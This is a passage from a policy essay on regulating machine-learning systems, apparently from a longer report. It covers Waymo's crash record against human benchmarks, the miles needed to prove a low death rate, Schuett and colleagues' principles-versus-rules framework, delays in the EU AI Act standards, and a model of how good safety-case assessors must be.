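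Waymo's own researchers wrote the latest peer-reviewed comparison, which the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted, according to Awan (2026). *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compares 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with human driving in the same places and at the same times. The time of day matters because human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo (2026) reports that its fleet drives four times as large a share of its miles overnight as the average person does. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that people who drove in the same mix of places and times as Waymo would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as human drivers in general, depending on the type of crash.

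*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for IIHS, compared Waymo's driverless crashes with police records for human drivers in the same urban areas. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes, whereas human drivers often don't report crashes at all. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%, and used only the Waymo driverless crashes in that group for the comparison.

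| Comparison | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Waymo's rate relative to human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Reportable to police | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Any injury | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Airbag deployed | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
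| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

Subjective judgements about which crashes to count could not plausibly reverse the IIHS result. Human drivers would have had about 203 reportable crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, and the researchers counted 64 for Waymo. To reach 203, they would have had to count more than half of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their sample, including many minor bumps.

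The size of the benefit is less certain because it depends on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give human drivers 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo gives 6.71 on its public data page. Waymo raises the human figure to account for injuries not reported to the police, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment and cover the whole urban area. Waymo's injury crash rate in the city is 76% lower than human drivers' by Teoh and colleagues' figures and 90% lower by Waymo's own, but the two sets of figures also cover different periods.

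Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries. Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) estimated the effect for driverless cars from all operators, using crashes above a minimum severity. People were injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with someone inside, the share rose to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployment have fallen by about as much as crashes with injuries.

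New cars might explain some of the rest. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a "risk subsidy", in which features such as automatic emergency braking hide that the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. The subsidy seems small for Waymo. According to the company, an insurance study over 25 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for human drivers of recent models.

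### Why a good record does not vindicate the safety case

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than average human drivers on the streets they use. Waymo writes a safety case, but the lower crash rate could have many other causes, including expensive sensors, staff who help the cars remotely, a decision to stay off freeways for years, and the fact that a computer doesn't drive drunk or get distracted by a phone.

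Graydon and Holloway explain in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that safe products and compliance with a standard may occur together because careful developers produce both. Several participants at a 2014 workshop they organised thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards.

A good safety record is not enough to show that the standard behind it is the best kind. Graydon and Holloway note that aviation software has an excellent record, and it generally follows DO-178C, a standard that people often call prescriptive. If we judged standards by such records, we would have to conclude both that safety cases are best, based on Waymo, and that prescribed activities are best, based on airliners.

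Researchers also cannot compare Waymo with its competitors. Cruise had a safety case too, and it stopped driverless operation after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. To study whether better safety cases go with lower crash rates, outside researchers would need many companies' mileage data and safety cases, and they don't have access to either.

Waymo itself says only that it uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and that crash data provide a check afterwards. A good crash record can therefore support the safety case's predictions. To show that writing the safety case reduced harm, Waymo would need to publish other evidence, such as a list of releases it delayed or changed because someone found a fault in the argument.

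### How many miles would prove a low death rate?

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are so rare that even a perfect record proves little at first. Suppose a fleet has a constant rate of λ fatal crashes per mile, and these crashes are independent of each other. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−λ*n*). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

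- e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05
- λ*n* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3
- λ ≈ 3/*n*

If a company's cars drive *n* miles without a fatal crash, the company can be 95% confident that their fatal crash rate is below 3/*n* per mile. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its cars do better, a company needs 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

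Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, which is close to the distance required, but its record includes fatal crashes, and each one increases that distance. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. This crash counts against Waymo because comparisons with human drivers include crashes regardless of fault.

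The required distance also depends on the benchmark. The national figure counts deaths on all roads, including freeways. Data from Teoh and colleagues imply that human-driven cars were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities. This rate is a closer match for Waymo's driving, and using it halves the required distance.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 per 100 million |
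|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |

Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

Small improvements take far longer to prove. Over 5 billion miles, the national death rate would produce about 55 deaths, and a rate 20% lower would produce about 44. Random variation could easily shift either number by six or seven, so a company whose cars were 20% safer would have only about a 50% chance of proving it. Death rates would probably differ much less between two ways of regulating the same cars than between robotaxis and human drivers, so comparing deaths is very unlikely to show whether goal-based or prescriptive standards are safer.

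#### Software updates and new conditions

The formula assumes that the rate stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software and pools the miles from all versions. Suppose the newest version has driven 10 million miles without a fatal crash. Those miles alone show only that its rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 27 times the national figure. The earlier miles help if the new version drives at least as safely as the old ones. Somebody has to argue for that with other evidence, so the statistics depend on a safety argument.

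According to Jang, an early comparison at 7.1 million miles put Waymo's injury-crash rate 80% below that of human drivers. Waymo reports a rate 82% lower at 271 million miles. The methods changed between the two comparisons, but a serious decline in safety over many updates would probably have shown up. The average still might not reveal one bad update if Waymo corrected it quickly, or if it is recent and cars have not yet driven far with it.

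Crashes may not be independent either. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty update, a power cut or an overloaded phone network could affect hundreds of robotaxis at once, since they all have the same computer driver. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars stuck at dark traffic lights. If a fleet drove 275 million miles without such an event, those miles would provide no evidence of how it would cope with one.

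A company that moves to different roads also needs new evidence about its cars and a new human benchmark. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways and comes from cities with little snow. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania differs about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road.

### A study that could separate the two approaches

Graydon and Holloway recommend deciding first what it means for a standard to "work". Under one of their definitions, a standard works if developers who follow it make fewer dangerous mistakes, or catch more of them before release. Researchers could test this in an experiment, without waiting for accidents.

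An experiment could give 72 teams of professional engineers the same unfinished pedestrian detector, budget and deadline. Half the teams, chosen at random, would follow a prescriptive standard with a technique table, and the other half would follow a goal-based standard that requires a safety case. Independent assessors would spend the same number of hours on every team and could send work back. Both groups would then face the same amount of regulation, but of different types. Another 36 teams with no standard would show whether either approach helps at all.

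Before the experiment, the researchers plant 20 dangerous faults in the detector. The techniques in the table should catch ten of them, such as a programming error in the code that loads the images. A separate group of specialists chooses the other ten without seeing the table. These specialists might remove every wheelchair user from the night-time training images. People who do not know which standard each team followed then count the remaining faults and measure how many pedestrians each detector misses on secret test images.

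This experiment would test the main theoretical claim on each side. Teams using the prescriptive standard should leave fewer familiar faults if prescription preserves experience, and teams using the goal-based standard should leave fewer unfamiliar faults if goals make engineers think about their own product. If the number of remaining faults has a standard deviation of about three among teams using the same standard, 36 teams in each group would give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of two faults.

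Recruiting engineers would be the hardest part of such a study. Graydon and Holloway warn that students are easy to recruit but may not represent professionals, and that few volunteers could spare the time to write a full-scale safety argument. They suggest that companies let employees donate time to such studies, as they already do for reviewing technical papers. Even then, a short exercise could not reproduce years of commercial pressure or show whether a company keeps its safety case up to date.

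A regulator could test those things by randomly assigning real applicants to one approach or the other, with equal time for review. Robotaxis would be a poor choice for this test because there are too few companies to randomise. Even with injury crashes as the measure, detecting a 20% difference between two fleets that were both about as safe as Waymo's would take roughly 530 million miles per fleet.

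Medical devices are more promising for a trial because there are many more manufacturers. But manufacturers have recalled only about 6% of authorised AI devices, so a trial would need roughly 1,450 devices in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the recall rate to 4%. The regulator could get an answer sooner by also counting serious malfunctions, as long as both groups had to report them in the same way.

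## What can be prescribed before the techniques are proven?

Nobody has run such a trial, but companies already sell systems that rely on machine learning, so regulators have to decide now which requirements to write in detail. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose a way to make this decision for frontier AI. They distinguish specific "rules", such as requiring developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, from broad "principles", such as requiring frontier AI systems to be safe and secure. They recommend starting mainly with principles, which resemble the goals in a goal-based standard, and adding rules as knowledge improves.

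### How specific should a requirement be, and who should write it?

Schuett and colleagues want policymakers to judge each requirement separately instead of choosing one approach for a whole set of regulations. They use four questions to decide how specific a requirement can be:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it?
- How important is legal certainty?
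- How closely do companies' incentives match the aim of the regulation?

A regulator can understand a failure well without knowing much about how to fix it. It may know, for example, that pedestrian detectors miss wheelchair users at night, but not whether more night images or a better camera would solve the problem. A rule about the number of night images would then be premature.

The legislature, a regulator or a standards body could write the details, depending on which has the expertise, can update its text quickly, and has incentives that match the public interest. Standards bodies usually write the most detailed requirements, but they can be slow when many parties have to agree, and industry may dominate them. Delegating the work also does not supply missing knowledge, so the paper warns against too much detail even in voluntary standards.

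Schuett and colleagues applied their questions to nine safety practices that the British government had described before its AI summit in 2023.

| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason | Who could write the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety frameworks | Broad | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities | Developers, overseen by regulators |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Broad | The methods are new, and the best one can vary between models | Developers |
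| Reporting information about models | Specific | The useful categories are fairly clear, and companies have reasons to withhold them | Regulators |
| Security against theft | In between | Security experts know a lot, but AI may have weaknesses of its own | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software, less so for AI | Software companies already run such schemes | Regulators, with more left to standards bodies and developers for AI |
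| Labels for AI-generated material | Fairly specific | Other fields have standards to adapt | Standards bodies, with developers' expertise |
| Research on AI risks | Broad | Experts disagree about priorities | Government institutes for topics, researchers for methods |
| Preventing misuse | Broad | The best techniques keep changing | Standards bodies for objectives, developers for methods |
| Checks on training data | Broad | Nobody fully understands how data can create risks | Developers, perhaps with recommendations from standards bodies |

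The paper broadly recommends specific requirements for disclosure and for work that other industries already know how to do, and broad requirements where a rule would have to specify how to make a model safe. It expresses great uncertainty about exactly how specific the requirements for each practice should be. The EU's code of practice, published a year later, follows much the same pattern. It sets fixed deadlines for incident reports but requires only "appropriate" safety mitigations.

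Their verdict on labels for AI-generated material is less convincing, because they acknowledge that people can tamper with watermarks, the hidden signals that identify such material. A standard borrowed from another field can specify a label's format, but it does not make the label hard to remove.

### What does a regulator have to know?

The second of the four questions is useful well beyond frontier AI. The table below applies it to seven common requirements, ordered roughly by how much a regulator must know to justify them.

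| Requirement | What the regulator must know | Is this known for machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Which events are serious enough to report | Mostly |
| Record keeping | What an investigator would need to reconstruct an event | Mostly |
| Declared operational design domain | That performance depends on conditions, but not which conditions are safe | Yes, for systems with a defined task |
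| Independent assessment | That competent assessors exist and can get the facts | In some industries |
| Runtime monitor | A property that a simple program can check, and a safe action if the check fails | For some tasks, such as confirming that a road is clear |
| Training or testing technique | That the technique reduces dangerous failures in this kind of system | Rarely |
| Numerical threshold | That the number tracks harm, and how much harm is acceptable | Rarely |

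Mistakes in the first few requirements also do less harm. If a 15-day deadline for incident reports turns out to be too short, the regulator can extend it, and no company will have built a worse product in the meantime. If a regulator prescribes an ineffective training technique, however, companies may spend money on it that they could have spent on something better.

Reports and records can also help regulators learn enough to write later rules. Without knowing how to train a safe driving system, a regulator could require every robotaxi operator to publish its driverless mileage, as Waymo already does. Researchers could then compare the operators' crash rates and try to find out why some are lower.

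If a company declares that its car's operational design domain is city streets at up to 50 km/h, the assessor knows what the evidence has to cover, and anyone who sees the car on a motorway knows that something is wrong. Declaring a domain does not, however, make a system safe within it.

A regulator can require assessors to be independent and can give them access to internal data, but it cannot create expertise by requiring it. If few people understand a technology well enough to criticise a safety case, mandatory assessment may be only a formality until more people gain that expertise.

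Numerical thresholds, such as limits on perplexity, need less justification when crossing them leads to more testing instead of a ban, because the only harm from an overcautious threshold is then some unnecessary testing.

### Why the EU's AI standards ran late

The EU relied on standards bodies to supply the details of its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, record keeping, accuracy and robustness. Its first request, in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025, which the two bodies missed. The Commission updated the request in June 2025. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025, but Council of the EU slides give August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates.

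In a Substack newsletter, Smith attributes the delay to a tight timetable, the need for an unusually large and diverse committee to agree, and requests for standards in areas that had no state of the art. More time or a smaller committee could help with the first two problems, but neither would give the committee a reliable test of robustness if nobody had developed one.

CEN and CENELEC responded by shortening the procedure. Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can skip the final vote on a draft if its public consultation has a positive outcome. They then leave any comments from the consultation for the next version, so the first version may contain errors that somebody has already pointed out. They call the measure exceptional and temporary. According to the law firm CMS, critics say the shorter procedure and a smaller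 group of drafters weaken the principle of consensus.

Schuett and colleagues warn regulators about handing important details to a standards body whose process is opaque. The Commission keeps some control because it reviews each finished standard before deciding whether to list it in the *Official Journal*, but outsiders have less opportunity to check the process. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

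#### Which standard came first?

On 30 July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, on quality management. It covers how an AI company organises and maintains its quality system, which can be specified without settling how to make a neural network robust. The Act's article on quality management also provided a clear list to follow, and BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) explains that the standard takes its structure from that article.

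The other standards requested for high-risk systems were still in development on 21 October, according to European Parliament Research. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) had gone out for consultation in May. The joint committee has published 18 documents, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, but these include background reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists.

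The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers of these models to the code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

#### What the EU postponed

In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons. For uses that the Act itself lists, including some biometric systems, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

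The Commission had proposed to link the start to when the standards were ready, but the final law fixes the dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. If a robustness standard is still missing in December 2027, developers will have to argue directly that their systems are robust enough to satisfy the Act. The fixed dates also prevent companies on the standards committee from postponing the law by delaying the committee's work.

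Even then, a manufacturer that sells the first unit of a model before the relevant cut-off date may keep selling that model, possibly for years, without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. This gives the maker of a learned component a reason to avoid large updates, including ones that would make the component safer.

The EU postponed the record-keeping duties along with the robustness duties, although a company can keep logs without a proven way to make its model robust. It could have introduced the simpler duties on time and delayed only those that depended on unfinished methods. It would still have needed national authorities to enforce the simpler duties, and companies would have had to adapt to the Act in stages.

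### The assumptions behind starting with goals

Schuett and colleagues base their recommendation on seven assumptions, and accept that more rules might be preferable if any of them is wrong. Two of the assumptions are that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that many safety practices are still new. Later events support both. METR reported in 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure, and the EU's standards bodies have struggled to write standards even for systems much narrower than frontier models.

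The authors also assume that frontier developers are best placed to invent safety practices, because they employ many of the leading researchers and have unrestricted access to their models. OpenAI, for example, developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. But the authors themselves credit METR with the original idea behind frontier safety frameworks, and researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS. Developers may have a clear advantage in techniques that change a model, though outsiders have contributed a great deal to how companies organise and check safety work.

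Another assumption is that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, since competition encourages developers to spend too little on safety. The weakened commitments that SaferAI found in some companies' frameworks support this. However, a company that interprets a goal too generously may also look for loopholes in a rule. The paper acknowledges that poor incentives could favour either approach. They are a reason for close oversight under both.

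The assumption that regulators have limited expertise and information is now partly out of date in Europe, because the Commission can demand information from developers. It is less certain whether its staff can find the weak points in that information.

The paper also assumes that frontier developers can cope with unclear requirements, because there are only a few of them and they are rich. This still seems reasonable for those companies, but it does not hold for most manufacturers of high-risk systems, many of which are small. The EU found that missing standards had made the AI Act more burdensome than expected. A regulator who applied the same approach to medical devices would need to give manufacturers more guidance.

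The remaining assumption, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, is the most doubtful. Schuett and colleagues say that judging is significantly easier, but offer no evidence. The Federal Aviation Administration, which could not independently assess the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software, would presumably have struggled to write a good rule for it too. But writing a simple rule against relying on a single sensor would not have required understanding the software in detail.

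If regulators cannot judge arguments well, they should start with more rules. The paper recommends that they urgently build expertise and suggests placing some of their staff permanently in developers' offices.

### How good does the assessor have to be?

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much a goal-based standard depends on the assessor. Suppose a sound safety measure cuts a system's risk by 80% and an unsound one does nothing.

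Under the prescriptive standard, every company uses the same technique, which works with probability *q*. Under the goal-based standard, each company chooses a measure and argues for it. A share *s* of these arguments is sound. The assessor accepts every sound argument and rejects a share *c* of the unsound ones, and companies do not deploy rejected systems. Then:

sound share of accepted arguments = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*))

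Suppose 100 companies apply and half of their arguments are sound. If the assessor catches only 20% of the 50 unsound arguments, the other 40 are accepted, so only 50 of the 90 accepted arguments (56%) are sound. The table compares this with three other cases.

| Sound arguments submitted (*s*) | Unsound arguments caught (*c*) | Systems accepted | Sound share of accepted | Average cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
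| 50% | 20% | 90 | 56% | 44% |
| 50% | 80% | 60 | 83% | 67% |
| 20% | 20% | 84 | 24% | 19% |
| 20% | 80% | 36 | 56% | 44% |

A prescribed technique with a 30% chance of working would cut risk by 24% on average. That is worse than three of the goal-based cases but better than the one in which most arguments are unsound and the assessor catches few of the unsound ones. If 20% of arguments were sound, the goal-based standard would do better than this technique only if the assessor caught more than about 42% of the unsound ones.

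These averages cover only systems in use, so they leave out the benefit of keeping dangerous systems off the market. Suppose each system without a sound measure causes one unit of harm. The prescribed technique would leave an expected 76 units of harm across 100 systems. The worst goal-based case would leave 68, because the assessor rejects 16 dangerous systems. But if the accepted companies expanded to serve the rejected companies' customers, the harm would rise to about 81 units.

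A rejection is also final in the model. If a company could submit the same unsound argument up to three times, and each review had an independent 80% chance of catching the fault, the argument would pass 49% of the time. If half of the original arguments were sound, the share of accepted arguments that were sound would fall from 83% to 67%.

Prescriptive and goal-based standards also differ in how failures are spread across companies, which an average doesn't show. If every company must use a technique with a 30% chance of working, there is a 70% chance that it fails at all of them at once. Under a goal-based standard, some companies will probably choose better measures than others. However, a regulator may find it easier to recognise and correct a single mistake that everyone has made.

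Measured values of *s* and *c* would be more useful than invented ones. Researchers could estimate *c* by planting faults in safety cases and counting how many an assessor finds. A regulator could do this with its own staff before deciding how much to leave to argument.

### Prescribing the evidence instead of the technique

A regulator can also specify what kind of evidence it wants without specifying how to build the system. SW01, the draft British rule for air traffic software, took this approach. As Bishop and colleagues describe it, a company had to argue that:

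- its evidence came from a known version of the software
- the safety requirements were correct and sufficient
- the software satisfied them
- engineers could trace each requirement through to the finished software, and nothing else in the software would undermine safety

Companies could choose their own development methods, but SW01 limited what counted as an acceptable argument for each goal, partly to discourage them from preparing arguments that had no chance of succeeding.

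Each safety requirement also had an assurance evidence level from 1 to 5, based mainly on how critical the function was. The company set the level, subject to the regulator's acceptance. An assurance evidence level determines how much rigour the regulator expects in the argument and evidence, whereas a safety integrity level helps developers choose suitable practices.

At the higher levels, SW01 called for a second independent argument, with its own direct and backing evidence. Suppose a controller's screen must show an aircraft's new position within two seconds. The first argument could rely on timed tests of the finished system, backed by records showing that the timer was accurate. The second could rely on an analysis of the longest time the program can take, backed by evidence that the analysis tool is reliable. Bishop and colleagues give two reasons for requiring both. One type of evidence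 may be too weak to support a demanding claim, and it is easier to miss something in a long, detailed argument.

In the model above, a second argument would give the assessor another chance to catch an unsound system, but it would not make up for a weak assessor. If the two chances were independent, an assessor who catches 80% of faults would let through 2 of the 50 unsound systems instead of 10, raising the share of accepted systems that are sound from 83% to 96%. An assessor who catches 20% would let through 32 instead of 40, raising the share only from 56% to 61%.

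Independent evidence is also difficult to obtain with machine learning. Two sets of test images may both leave out wheelchair users if the same cameras recorded them and the same staff selected them. Test results and a record of supervised driving in another city would be more independent if different people collected them.

SW01's requirement for a known version would transfer well to a learned component if the version included the trained weights. A developer who retrained the component would then have to explain why any older evidence still applied. The tracing requirement would be much harder to meet, as it is under EN 50716.

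Large organisations such as National Air Traffic Services approved their own safety cases under procedures that the British aviation regulator had accepted, and the regulator audited a sample. Smaller organisations typically submitted theirs to the regulator. A regulator that adopted this arrangement for machine learning would need to examine large developers' arguments much more often at first, because neither side would yet have much experience of which arguments turn out to be wrong.
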